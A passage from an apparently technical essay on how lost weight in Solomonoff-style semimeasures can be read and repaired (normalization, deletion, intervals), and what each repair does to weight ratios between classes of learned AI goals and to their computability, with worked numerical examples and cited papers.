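These add up to 1, so no probability is missing once stopped sequences count as outcomes.

On the ignorance reading, the sequence continues, but nobody knows how. The weight lost at x may be divided among the continuations of x in any proportions. Each way of dividing it gives a different probability distribution over infinite sequences, and the semimeasure represents the set of all these distributions. Wyeth and Hutter call this set the core. It contains every distribution that gives each set of sequences at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Sets of distributions used this way are called credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes them as a simple way to represent uncertainty that no single distribution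 captures.

Wyeth and Hutter give a simple defective example. The empty string weighs 1, and every nonempty string of n bits weighs 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, half of what a fair coin would give it. Half of the weight is lost, all of it before the first bit. On the literal reading, there is an even chance of no output, and otherwise the bits are fair coin flips. On the ignorance reading, the probability that the first bit is 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

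A set of distributions gives a range of expected values. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which equals the lowest expected value in the set. For payoffs that are never negative, it integrates, over all levels b from 0 up, the weight of the sequences whose payoff is at least b. Suppose that in their example a first bit of 1 gives a payoff of 10 and a first bit of 0 gives 2. The weight is 1 for levels up to 2, because every endless sequence has a payoff of at least 2, and 1/4 for levels between 2 and 10, so the integral is 2 × 1 + 8 × 1/4 = 4. The distribution with the lowest expected value gives the same result, 10 × 1/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 4.

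If producing no output has a payoff of 0, the literal reading gives 10 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 3. The two readings also differ when every payoff falls by 10. The worst-case value falls by 10, to −6, so this change cannot alter which action looks best. The literal value becomes −2 rather than −7, because the payoff for no output stays at 0. The two readings give the same value when 0 is the lowest possible payoff, because the worst continuation is then no better than ending. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for non-negative rewards that include 0, the Choquet integral equals a standard measure of expected reward for AIXI.

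Admitting ignorance does not require assuming the worst. In the same example, the best distribution gives 10 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 8, and splitting the lost half evenly between the two bits gives 6. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and suggest that researchers might instead look for a philosophically justified way to rescale the weights. Wyeth's announcement of the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, is a little more favourable to pessimism. There, Wyeth presents the results as one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural, and says their implications need further study. Part of that evidence is that the worst-case value is sometimes easier to approximate, but this is more a practical reason to use that value than a reason to expect the worst.

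How to interpret the missing weight remains open. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) says that anyone extending its results to AIXI must specify, among other things, how to treat this weight. One option is to add a permanent "terminated" observation, but this changes the environment, so the assumptions behind the results need checking again.

### What the loss could mean for goals

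Martin and colleagues, and Wyeth and Hutter, wrote about what an agent expects to observe. Applying their readings to the goals that training produces is an extrapolation, but a fairly direct one. The lost weight could mean that no goal was specified, or that there is a goal but we cannot say which.

Suppose first that a program that never finishes corresponds to having no goal. On the four-program machine, the system then has goal A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, C with 1/8, and no goal with 1/8. A system with no goal might, for example, have a collection of habits that don't amount to one. Leaving out such systems doesn't change the ratios between the goals' probabilities, but it raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 4/7, so a claim about the probability of a single goal should state which systems it covers.

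If the lost weight means an unknown goal, the missing 1/8 could belong to A, B or C. Giving it all to C makes B and C equally heavy, at 1/4 each. Giving it all to B makes B three times as heavy as C. The ratio, which was 2, now lies anywhere between 1 and 3. More generally, if S weighs s, N weighs n and the lost weight is L, the ratio of S to N lies between

s / (n + L) and (s + L) / n

S is certain to be heavier only if s − n is greater than the missing weight, L. For example, if s is 0.36 and n is 0.04, their ratio is nine. But if L is 0.5, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 21.5, so the argument no longer establishes even that S is the heavier class.

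For endless sequences, it matters where weight is lost as well as how much. On the machine in the table, let S be the goals whose ratings begin with 00 and N those whose ratings begin with 01. Under M, S has weight 1/2 and N has weight 3/8, a ratio of 4/3. The weight lost at 01 can only go to continuations of 01, which are all in N, so it doesn't affect this ratio. Only the 1/8 lost at the start could go to either class, which puts the ratio between 1 and 5/3.

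Even the literal reading doesn't settle whether an incomplete goal counts toward N. A program that prints 01 and then stalls rates two situations and never rates a third. If its output counts as a goal, the ratio is 4/3. If only complete goals count, N is 1/4 and the ratio rises to 2.

Both readings have the further problem that the amount of lost weight depends on the reference machine. Suppose a new machine reads one extra bit at the start, then runs forever if the bit is 0 and passes the remaining input to the four-program machine if it is 1. A, B and C now weigh 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the lost weight has grown from 1/8 to 9/16. B still has twice the weight of C, but the supposed chance of having no goal has risen from 12.5% to about 56%, and on the ignorance reading the ratio of B to C could be anything from 0.2 to 11.

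The same change works on a universal machine, which stays universal and needs only one more bit for each description. The change does not affect training, so the lost weight alone cannot measure how often training fails to produce a goal, or how uncertain we should be about which goal it produces. Using it for either purpose requires a reason based on training for choosing a machine on which that share of the programs never finish.

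## Choosing a repair and seeing which comparisons it changes

The main ways to get probabilities from a weighting that loses weight are to divide every weight by the total, to rescale at every step, to delete the programs that stall, or to leave the loss in place and report ranges. The choice of repair can change which of two goals is more probable.

### Four repairs

For goals specified as finished texts, the simplest repair is to divide every weight by the total, which is the halting probability Ω:

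P(x) = m(x) / Ω

Every weight changes by the same factor, so all ratios between goals, and between classes of goals, stay the same.

Endless sequences have no such total, because M(x) covers everything that begins with x. One substitute is to fix a length n and compare only strings of that length:

Pₙ(x) = (weight of all n-bit strings that begin with x) / (weight of all n-bit strings)

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), which trains neural networks on the outputs of random programs, calls this limit normalization. It amounts to running random programs and discarding every output shorter than n bits. The paper notes the disadvantage that the probability of a short string depends on n.

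Solomonoff normalization rescales at every step. The empty string gets probability 1, and the two continuations of each string x then divide its probability in proportion to their weights:

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where a is 0 or 1. The two shares always add up to the probability of x, so nothing goes missing.

A third repair deletes every program whose output ever stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call the result the measure mixture:

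D(x) = the limit, as n grows, of the total weight of all strings that extend x by n bits

A program that stops after 50 bits contributes nothing to longer strings, so the limit excludes it. The remaining total, D(empty), is still below 1, but dividing every D(x) by D(empty) gives a probability distribution. Deletion is the hardest of these repairs to compute.

The last option is to leave the loss in place. If lost weight represents ignorance, the probability of x lies between

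M(x) and M(x) + (the weight lost at all shorter strings that x begins with)

### One tree, four answers

Suppose again that each goal is a sequence of ratings, with 1 for each situation it favours. The weights for the first two situations are:

- M(empty) = 1
- M(0) = 0.5 and M(1) = 0.25
- M(00) = 0.1 and M(01) = 0.1
- M(10) = 0.2 and M(11) = 0.05

No weight is lost after the second rating. In 1,000 typical runs of the machine, 250 print nothing, 500 print 0 first, and 250 print 1 first. Of the 500 that print 0 first, 300 then stop, 100 go on to 00, and 100 go on to 01. All 250 that print 1 first continue, 200 to 10 and 50 to 11. Before any repair, 10 therefore has twice the weight of 00.

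Dividing by the total at length 2 keeps only the 450 runs that print at least two bits. The probability of 10 is 200/450, or 0.444, and that of 00 is 100/450, or 0.222. Deletion gives the same probabilities here only because no run stops later. If half of the runs that print 10 stopped before a third bit, deletion would leave 100 runs each for 10 and 00, making them equally probable.

Solomonoff normalization is applied one bit at a time, counting only the runs that print a next bit. Of the 750 runs that print a first bit, 500 print 0, so 0 has probability 2/3. Of the 200 runs that continue after 0, half print another 0, so 00 has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.333. Of the 250 runs that continue after 1, 200 print 0, so 10 has probability 1/3 × 200/250 = 0.267. This repair makes 00 more probable than 10.

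With the loss left in place, 10 could have any probability from 0.2 to 0.45, and 00 any probability from 0.1 to 0.65. These ranges overlap, so neither string is certain to be more probable.

| Repair | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 10 ÷ 00 | 0 ÷ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Total at length 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Solomonoff normalization | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.8 | 2 |
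| Deletion | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Intervals | 0.1–0.65 | 0.1–0.65 | 0.2–0.45 | 0.05–0.3 | 0.31–4.5 | 1–3 |

### Which ratios survive

In the last two columns, Solomonoff normalization keeps the ratio of 0 to 1 but changes the ratio of 10 to 00, while deletion changes the first ratio and keeps the second. No probability distribution can keep all the original ratios. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stay in the proportions 100, 100, 200 and 50, then the ratio of 0 to 1 must be 200 to 250, which differs from the original, because the probability of each one-bit string is the sum of the probabilities of the two strings that extend it.

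The change under Solomonoff normalization depends on how much weight survives each step. Call (M(z0) + M(z1)) / M(z) the survival share at z. It is 0.75 at the empty string, 0.4 at 0 and 1 at 1. Normalization divides the weight of a string by the survival shares at all the shorter strings it begins with. Two strings have the same shares up to the point where they part, so those shares cancel. The later ones do not:

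M_norm(10) / M_norm(00) = (0.2 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 1) = 0.8

Rescaling step by step is therefore guaranteed to preserve ratios only between alternatives that share the same past, such as 10 and 11.

Some comparisons between goals have this form. Suppose that "move right" and "reach the coin" give the same ratings to the first 50 situations and different ratings to the 51st. The two possible ratings of situation 51 follow the same 50 ratings, so normalization does not change the ratio of their weights. It may still change the ratio of the weights of longer strings of ratings, because the survival shares can differ after situation 51.

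The result can also depend on the order of the situations. In the tree, suppose that the 300 runs that stop after 0 have rated situation 1 and would never rate situation 2, and that the 250 silent runs would rate neither. If situation 2 comes first, all 550 of these runs print nothing. The whole loss then falls at the empty string, before the strings branch, so Solomonoff normalization makes the goal that favours only situation 1 twice as probable as the goal that favours neither. In the original order, the same goal was the less probable of the two. Deletion gives a ratio of 2 in either order, because it depends only on whether a run eventually rates every situation. When symbols arrive over time, their order is part of the problem, but a list of situations usually has no natural order.

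Deletion has a different limitation, which is that it can give a string less than its original weight. On the ignorance reading, the probability that a goal begins with 0 is at least 0.5, because the weight lost after 0 still belongs to some continuation of 0, but deletion gives only 0.444. Solomonoff normalization avoids this problem because, as Leike and Hutter note, it gives every string at least its original weight. Deletion makes sense if stalled programs represent systems with no complete goal and we are asking which goal a system has, given that it has one. It is a poor choice if they represent systems whose goals are partly unknown.

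### Predicting bits that copy arbitrary bits

Lattimore and colleagues found a case in which normalization determines whether a prediction ever becomes certain. They considered sequences such as 00 11 11 00 11, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The odd-numbered bits can be anything and need not follow a computable rule. The standard guarantee for universal prediction does not apply, because it assumes that the whole sequence comes from a computable probability distribution. For six years, researchers had not known whether a universal predictor would still learn to copy.

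They proved that the normalized version does learn it, in the sense that the probability M_norm assigns to the correct even-numbered bit tends to 1 as the sequence grows. The same is true of any pattern for which some program guesses correctly infinitely often and never guesses wrong, even if it sometimes declines to guess. The program must either guess or decline on each history that actually occurs, but it need not respond to other histories.

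The proof compares the programs that print the wrong bit with those that print the right one. A copying mistake is easy to detect, so a machine can run any program and halt when that program makes its first mistake. Up to a constant factor, programs for the wrong continuation therefore have no more weight than programs that print that continuation and then halt. Since m(x)/M(x) tends to 0 along any infinite sequence, the weight of the wrong bit becomes negligible relative to that of the right one.

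Without normalization, the probability of the right bit can fail to approach 1. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues first built strings at which almost all the weight is lost. Such a string can be produced by a program that runs all other programs in parallel and tracks the weight of the two possible continuations of its own output. Whenever it finds that one of them weighs more than 1/2¹⁰⁰, it prints the opposite bit. Each printed bit excludes more than 1/2¹⁰⁰ of weight, so the program can print only finitely many bits before it searches forever without printing another. The two continuations of the final string together weigh at most 2/2¹⁰⁰. If the program has 40 bits, the string weighs at least 1/2⁴⁰, so at most 1/2⁵⁹ of its weight passes to its continuations.

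Joining suitable strings of this kind gives an infinite sequence that repeatedly loses almost all its weight. Writing every bit twice then gives a sequence with the copying pattern. Along this sequence, the unnormalized probability of the correct even-numbered bit keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1.

The ratio between the right and wrong bits is nevertheless the same in both versions. Let x be the sequence so far, r the right next bit and w the wrong one. Normalization divides the weights of both continuations by the same sum, so

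M_norm(xr) / M_norm(xw) = M(xr) / M(xw)

For example, suppose M gives the right bit a probability of 0.3 and the wrong bit 0.003, leaving 0.697 unassigned. Normalization raises these to about 0.99 and 0.0099, but the right bit is still 100 times as probable as the wrong one. Since the normalized probability of the right bit tends to 1, this ratio grows without limit under both M and M_norm. Both versions therefore eventually make the right bit far more probable than the wrong one, though M may not make it almost certain. Anyone who always bets on the more probable bit would make the same bets with either version.

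This setting resembles a common machine-learning task. In their example, a learner sees alternating images of characters and their labels. The images correspond to the odd-numbered bits and the labels to the even-numbered ones. A fairly simple rule probably connects each image to its label, but the images may not be chosen by any simple or even computable process. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, similarly treats classification as predicting the next label in a sequence of inputs and labels. A goal that rates whatever situations its environment presents has much the same structure.

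The theorem does not cover labels that follow a rule only most of the time. Lattimore and colleagues left that case open, along with the question of how fast the predictions converge.

### When stalled programs count as support

Ratios between broader classes can depend on the repair even after a long shared history. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A program supports the hypothesis if it never prints a non-black raven, so a program that stalls before printing one also counts.

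Suppose that the programs consistent with the observations so far have these weights:

| What the program prints next | Never prints a non-black raven | Prints one eventually |
|---|---|---|
| The observation that actually comes next | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Some other observation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nothing more | 0.20 | none |

The hypothesis has 0.72 of the total weight of 0.80, a probability of 90%. After the next observation, only the programs in the top row remain, and the probability falls to 0.50/0.56, or 89.3%. If we remove the stalled programs, as normalization does, and keep the other weights, the hypothesis starts at 0.52/0.60, or 86.7%, and the same observation raises it to 89.3%.

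The paper proves that on any computable sequence without a non-black raven, belief in the hypothesis falls infinitely often under the unnormalized M but only finitely often under M_norm. Stalled programs have such a large effect because they can be very short. A program that prints a wrong observation at step 1,000,003 has to specify that step, but a program can stall there because it is waiting for something that never happens. Belief in the hypothesis still tends to 1 under both versions, so the repair changes how belief responds to individual observations but not its limit.

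A class of goals defined by what its members never favour has the same feature. If N contains every goal that never favours deceiving people, a program that stalls before rating any case of deception belongs to N by default. Removing such programs may lower N's weight relative to its rival's. Anyone who defines a class this way should say whether it includes incomplete goals.

### Whether to normalize at all

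Solomonoff normalized because he thought the predictor should divide its probability between the symbols that might come next. Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (2013), calls this a "two-way" method, which allows only a 0 or a 1 as the next symbol. Solomonoff thought that programs that stop did not give useful output. If another symbol is sure to arrive, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 are incomplete because they should sum to 1, and normalization turns them into 0.75 and 0.25.

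Campbell prefers a three-way method, in which the next symbol may be 0 or 1, or the sequence may end. The missing 0.6 is then the probability of an ending. Campbell's main argument is that this method's predictions converge on the right probabilities for every computable process, including those that may stop, because the unnormalized prior gives at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any such process gives. The guarantee for the normalized prior covers only processes that never stop. Campbell takes an example from the statistician C. S. Wallace, in which a process prints data on the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight and ends after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to foresee that ending.

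Campbell adds that no real source of symbols is certain to run forever, and that a theory without a normalization step is simpler. However, Sterkenburg points out that if a sequential framework can encode any prediction problem in bits, it can also encode an ending. A process could print a code for "finished" and repeat it forever, so the predictor would not need missing weight to represent the end. This answers Campbell's argument about real processes, at least when the observer can tell that the process has ended.

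*Learning Universal Predictors* explains how to teach a network either set of weights. For the unnormalized weights, researchers add a symbol for "no more output" and train the network to predict it. For the normalized weights, they leave out that symbol and score the network only on the bits that each program printed. The paper also advises against teaching the network to predict an ending when a program merely reached a time limit, since the program might have printed more if given longer.

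The dispute often matters little for ordinary prediction. Hutter tells readers who are uneasy with semimeasures that they can ignore the technicality "without loss". *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* notes that normalization can make convergence either faster or slower. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's normalization the most attractive form, but say most researchers have kept the defective prior because it is technically convenient.

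The case against normalization is stronger for comparing whole sequences. Campbell lists the objection that there are several ways to normalize and no compelling reason to prefer one, and Wyeth and Hutter also see no canonical way to redistribute the lost weight. Solomonoff normalization is the only one that keeps the ratio between the weights of every string's two continuations, so it is a natural choice for predicting the next symbol. But someone comparing complete goals has no special reason to preserve those ratios rather than others.

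Sterkenburg also asks why one shouldn't start from a different prior that never loses weight, since the normalized prior is harder to compute than the original. One candidate is a weighted sum of all computable probability distributions. No algorithm can compute that sum either, but it needs no repair, and Sterkenburg finds its assumption that the data come from a computable distribution more natural. For goals, the equivalent would be to give weight only to programs that rate every situation. This is a reasonable way to avoid the problem, provided the argument defines its classes and compares their weights under the new prior from the start.

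### Changing the definition instead

Another possible way out is to choose a different definition of the universal prior. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare three:

- A Solomonoff prior is the weighting M for some universal machine fed fair coin flips.
- A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below, each with a positive weight.
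- A universally dominant semimeasure is any semimeasure of that kind that is never less than a fixed fraction of any other. The fraction may depend on the other semimeasure, but not on the string.

Solomonoff priors and universal mixtures are provably the same set of weightings, apart from the value for the empty string. A universal machine can read a code that names another machine and then imitate that machine. If the code has 5 bits, the imitated machine's semimeasure gets a weight of 1/32 in the mixture. Conversely, to give a machine's semimeasure a weight of 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8, a universal machine can assign that machine one 2-bit code and one 3-bit code. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing weights for the hypotheses.

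Sterkenburg notes that the coin need not be fair either, since a biased coin and a suitable machine can produce exactly the same prior. If the coin lands on 0 two thirds of the time, the program 000 has a weight of 8/27 and 111 has a weight of 1/27, although both are three bits long. Because the same prior can arise from weights that do not depend only on length, Sterkenburg doubts that the prior's success in prediction shows much about the value of simplicity.

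Moving from a Solomonoff prior to a universal mixture also doesn't avoid the loss. Wood and colleagues give a minimum for the share lost at each string. Any program that prints at least 1,000 bits can be made to stop after exactly 1,000 by putting instructions in front of it. If those instructions take 35 bits, including the number 1,000, then every 1,000-bit string loses at least 1/2³⁵ of its weight. The example tree, which loses nothing after 1, is therefore a simplification.

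Some universally dominant semimeasures are not Solomonoff priors, and some of them lose no weight at particular strings. Wood and colleagues construct one that gives 0 and 1 a weight of 1/2 each, so it loses no weight before the first bit. Dominance is enough to prove that predictions converge, so the usual convergence theorems are no reason to prefer a Solomonoff prior to another dominant semimeasure.

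Any two priors in this larger set differ by at most a constant factor in each direction. If neither gives a string more than 1,000 times the weight that the other does, switching between them can change the ratio of any two strings' weights by at most a factor of a million. Solomonoff normalization has no such limit. Campbell cites an objection by the mathematician Robert Solovay that every way of normalizing has an unboundedly large effect on the relative probability of some sequence. The sequences that Lattimore and colleagues built are an example, because normalization multiplies what remains by a huge factor at each step that loses almost all the weight. Choosing a repair can therefore change some ratios more than choosing a different reference machine can.

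Solomonoff normalization can change the weight of any particular goal only by a limited factor. If a 20-bit program prints a goal's ratings forever, every initial string of those ratings weighs at least 1/2²⁰. A probability can't exceed 1, so normalization can multiply that weight by at most 2²⁰, or about a million. Since it never lowers a weight, the ratio between two such goals can change by at most the same factor. This limit is useful only for very large ratios, and it is weaker for goals with longer programs.

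## Finding out what can be computed about the weights

A ratio between two classes of goals can be well defined but impossible to compute exactly, because no algorithm can compute the weights exactly. How close an algorithm can get, and whether anyone can tell how close it is, depends on the weighting and the repair.

### Running every program at once

As in the proof of the coding theorem, a computer can run all programs side by side, so that each eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Whenever a program of l bits finishes printing a string x, the computer adds 1/2ˡ to a running total for x. Suppose the total is 0.20 after a minute, 0.23 after an hour and 0.24 after a year. The total can't fall, so the weight of x is at least 0.24. But a 3-bit program that has been running all year might still print x tomorrow and add 1/8.

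Leike and Hutter sort weightings by how well an algorithm can do at this task. Three levels matter here:

- A weight is computable if an algorithm can take any margin of error, such as 0.001, and stop with an answer that close.
- It is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approach it from below, as the running total does. Every intermediate figure is a guaranteed minimum, but there is no sign of how much is missing.
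- It is limit computable if an algorithm's guesses eventually settle on it. The guesses may go up and down on the way, and there is no sign of when they have settled.

The running total shows that M, the universal weighting for endless sequences, is lower semicomputable.

### A sequence that defeats the predictor

To prove that M is not computable, suppose an algorithm could compute it. The algorithm could also compute the probability of each possible next bit, which for a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). We could then build a sequence one bit at a time, writing 0 if a 1 has a probability above 1/2 and writing 1 otherwise. Each bit has a probability of at most 1/2 given the bits before it, so M gives the first t bits a weight of at most 1/2ᵗ.

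This recipe is itself a program. If it is 50 bits long, every beginning of the sequence weighs at least 1/2⁵⁰. The two bounds contradict each other at the 51st bit, so the algorithm cannot exist. Allowing small errors doesn't change this. If they let each bit's probability reach 0.51, the bounds still contradict each other at the 52nd bit.

### What each repair costs

Leike and Hutter's results for M and its repaired versions are as follows, where the measure mixture is what remains after deleting every program whose output stops:

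| Weighting | Weight of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M, unrepaired | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| Solomonoff normalization | limit computable | limit computable |
| Measure mixture | not limit computable on some machines | not limit computable on some machines |
| Measure mixture, normalized | not limit computable on some machines | not limit computable on some machines |

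More thorough repairs give results that are harder to compute. Solomonoff normalization, which rescales at every step, loses the guaranteed lower bound. The normalized probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so subtracting the lower bounds for all the other strings from 1 would give an upper bound for each string. An algorithm that approached all the probabilities from below could therefore compute them, but the sequence above shows that normalized M can't be computed either.

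Even without normalization, the probability of a continuation is a fraction, M(xy)/M(x), and finding new programs can raise the numerator or the denominator, so an estimate can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that no algorithm can approximate this fraction from below. Their proof uses the sequence of copied bits on which M's probability for the copy does not approach 1. If such an algorithm existed, it could be used to build a new weighting that kept M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits, gave the copies probability 1, and could itself be approximated from below. M's weight is always at least a fixed fraction of the weight under any weighting that can be approximated this way. But along that sequence, the ratio of M's weight to the new weighting's shrinks towards zero, which is a contradiction.

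Deletion is harder still, because it depends on whether a program prints for ever. For example, a program that prints a 0 each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by 2 keeps its weight only if there are infinitely many such pairs. If it prints nothing for a long time, it may have found the last pair, or the next one may be far away. A new 0 doesn't show that more will follow. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which knowing the deleted weights would be enough to answer every question of this form. No limit algorithm can answer them all, so none can compute those weights. They prove this only for specially built machines, so it might not hold for a more convenient one.

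Dividing the weight of each finished text by the halting probability is a milder repair. Both numbers are lower semicomputable, so their quotient is limit computable.

Reporting a range works best, because stopping the computation early gives a range that may be too wide but still contains the correct one. In the earlier tree of ratings, the string 10 had a probability between 0.2 and 0.45. The lower end is M(10), which the running total approaches from below. The upper end is 1 minus the weights of 0 and 11, the strings that rule out 10. Running totals approach those weights from below too, so an algorithm can approach the upper end from above.

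### A ratio with half the weight unresolved

Suppose that after a month of running programs, class S has a confirmed weight of 0.10 and class N has 0.20. Programs with a total weight of 0.20 have printed goals outside both classes, and programs with the remaining 0.50 have not finished. The current guess is that S weighs half as much as N. If all the unfinished weight went to N, the ratio of S to N would be 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. If it all went to S, the ratio would be 0.60/0.20, or 3.

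The arithmetic is the same as when lost weight is treated as ignorance, except that some of the unfinished weight belongs to programs that will finish. Waiting therefore narrows the range of possible ratios, but only up to a point. Suppose programs that never finish hold 0.3 of the 0.5 unfinished weight, and the rest splits evenly. The confirmed weights then end up at 0.20 and 0.30, so the true ratio is 0.67. But anyone who can't rule out that the remaining programs will finish knows only that the ratio is between 0.33 and 1.67.

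A proof that particular programs never finish, or that they can only print goals outside both classes, would narrow the range. With the original confirmed weights, it would shrink like this:

| Weight still unresolved | Lowest ratio of S to N | Highest ratio of S to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Only when the unresolved weight is below 0.1 is N certain to be heavier.

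Knowing the halting probability would also help. The confirmed weights add up to 0.5, so if the halting probability were known to be 0.55, at most 0.05 could still be added and the last row would apply. But as Schmidhuber notes in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the time needed to find that probability's digits grows faster than any computable function.

Translating programs for one class into programs for the other avoids the problem. Suppose that adding 5 bits to any program for a goal in S gives a program for a different goal in N, as in the earlier comparison between a reward function and its negative. Then N weighs at least 1/32 as much as S. This holds even if we don't know which programs finish, because each new program finishes if and only if the old one does. This is probably the most promising way to defend a ratio, although the bound is often loose.

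For some pairs of classes, running programs can give a minimum for the ratio of their weights, but never a maximum, however long the programs run. Let N contain every goal that never favours deceiving people, including incomplete goals, and let S contain the rest. Once a program rates a case of deception favourably, its goal is confirmed to be in S, whatever the program outputs later. If the goals confirmed to be in S have a total weight of 0.10, N has a weight of at most 0.90, so the ratio of S to N is at least 1/9. Later discoveries can only raise this minimum.

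### Whether long-running programs can be written off

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay show how to compute, for any k, a time T such that an N-bit program still running at T has a probability below 1/2ᵏ of ever halting. This seems to offer a convenient rule, that a program which has run for a very long time will almost certainly never finish.

In this theorem, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times and choose a time at random from it. Their bound is the probability that the distribution gives to times after T, not the share of unfinished programs that later halt. For one distribution they construct, T can be about k plus a small constant, so a dozen or so steps may be enough to bring the probability below 1/1,000. Many programs on an ordinary machine halt after more than a dozen steps, so the bound cannot limit the weight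 of those programs.

Their small example shows the difference. A machine has eight 3-bit programs, of which two halt at step 1, four halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. At step 5, six programs are still running, and four of them will halt. Two thirds of the unresolved weight therefore belongs to programs that will halt. Comparing weights requires this fraction.

A second theorem concerns when programs halt. If a program halts at step t, then t can be described as the number of steps that program runs. A short program therefore cannot halt at a step whose number has no short description, and most large numbers have none. Calude and Stay conclude that, beyond a computable threshold, the times at which an N-bit program can halt become vanishingly rare. But there are at most 2ᴺ such programs and each halts at most once, so their halting times would become rare anyway, even if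 many of the programs halted late.

For each program length, there is a time after which no more programs of that length halt, but no algorithm can compute that time from the length. Even the threshold in the second theorem is impractical, since it grows exponentially with length. Calude and Stay cite a program of 3,484 bits that tests Goldbach's conjecture, for which the threshold exceeds 2⁶⁹⁶⁹ steps. They warn that the results depend on the machine, because someone can design a machine that makes a chosen computation look quick or slow.

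*Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021) uses this work to decide when to stop running programs while estimating complexities. That is a reasonable way to choose a cut-off for an experiment, but it does not narrow the range of 0.14 to 3.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defenses of universal priors don't work together. Defenders answer the complaint that the prior depends on the reference machine by saying that predictions made with different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that people can use computable approximations.

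Computable approximations need not converge with each other. For every computable probability distribution, a program can print an endless sequence that goes against its predictions and to which it gives probability 0. Neth takes this result from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963. Different approximations can give probability 0 to different sequences. In Neth's simplest illustration, one distribution treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another is certain that every bit is 0. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1. Neither is a serious approximation to M, but even serious ones are guaranteed to converge only if they give probability 0 to the same events.

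One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this would exclude some computable sequences from the start, whereas a universal prior was attractive because it excluded none. So the choice of machine may matter forever if we rely on computable approximations. Securing convergence instead requires a prior that is essentially uncomputable, and it is hard to see how such a prior could guide anyone.

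Normalization makes the approximation reply harder to defend. Suppose 0 and 1 have true weights of 0.50 and 0.25 as the next bit, so the normalized probability of 0 is 0.67. After a day of computing, the running totals are 0.20 and 0.10, which also give 0.67. After two days they are 0.20 and 0.25. Neither total is further from its true weight, but the normalized probability of 0 has dropped to 0.44. More computing never worsens the estimate of a string's weight under unrepaired M, but it can worsen the estimate under normalized M, as well as estimates of M's conditional probabilities, which are what a predictor uses.

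One response is that an ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a kind of "gold standard" for induction. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) require such ideals to be at least limit computable, because otherwise they cannot guide practical research. M and normalized M meet this requirement, but deletion does not on some machines.

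AIXI, the theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions, also fails this test, partly because no algorithm can tell whether two actions are exactly tied. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can pass. The same tolerance helps when comparing classes of goals. Guesses about which of two classes is heavier may keep changing if their weights are exactly equal, but they can settle if either answer is acceptable when the weights are within 1% of each other.

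Another response is that the approximations are only tools for reporting a person's probabilities, which come from the uncomputable prior. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. A third response is to accept that a prior expresses substantive assumptions about the world. Neth thinks the dilemma raises no new problem for people who hold this view, since they never expected everyone to converge.

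In some ways, M is easier to use in arguments about learned goals than in prediction, because a researcher can treat it as a theory of what training favours without supposing that anyone reasons with it. But the convergence reply is weaker here, because convergence requires data and people appeal to simplicity precisely when several goals fit the training data equally well. The choice of machine then matters whether or not anyone approximates the prior, and the researcher still needs a way to find the ratio of the goals' weights.

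### Limits on length and running time

The weights can be computed if the programs are limited in length and running time. Suppose a program counts only if it has at most 20 bits and prints its goal within 1,000 steps. A prefix-free machine has at most about a million programs that short, so running each for up to 1,000 steps takes at most about a billion steps. If at least one program finishes in time, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives a proper probability distribution in which every ratio is known exactly.

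If we limit only the length of programs, there are finitely many, but we still have to find out which of them halt. Limiting running time is enough in principle, because a machine needs a step to read each bit. It can read at most 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps, so the number of programs is again finite.

However, the limits can decide the result. Suppose the only goal in S has a 10-bit program that takes a million steps, and the only goal in N has a 12-bit program that takes 100 steps. S has no weight with a limit of 1,000 steps, but four times the weight of N with a limit of 10 million. Raising the limit indefinitely would recover the original weights, but Schmidhuber points out that no computable rule for setting the limit can recover M exactly, because M would then be computable.

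### The speed prior

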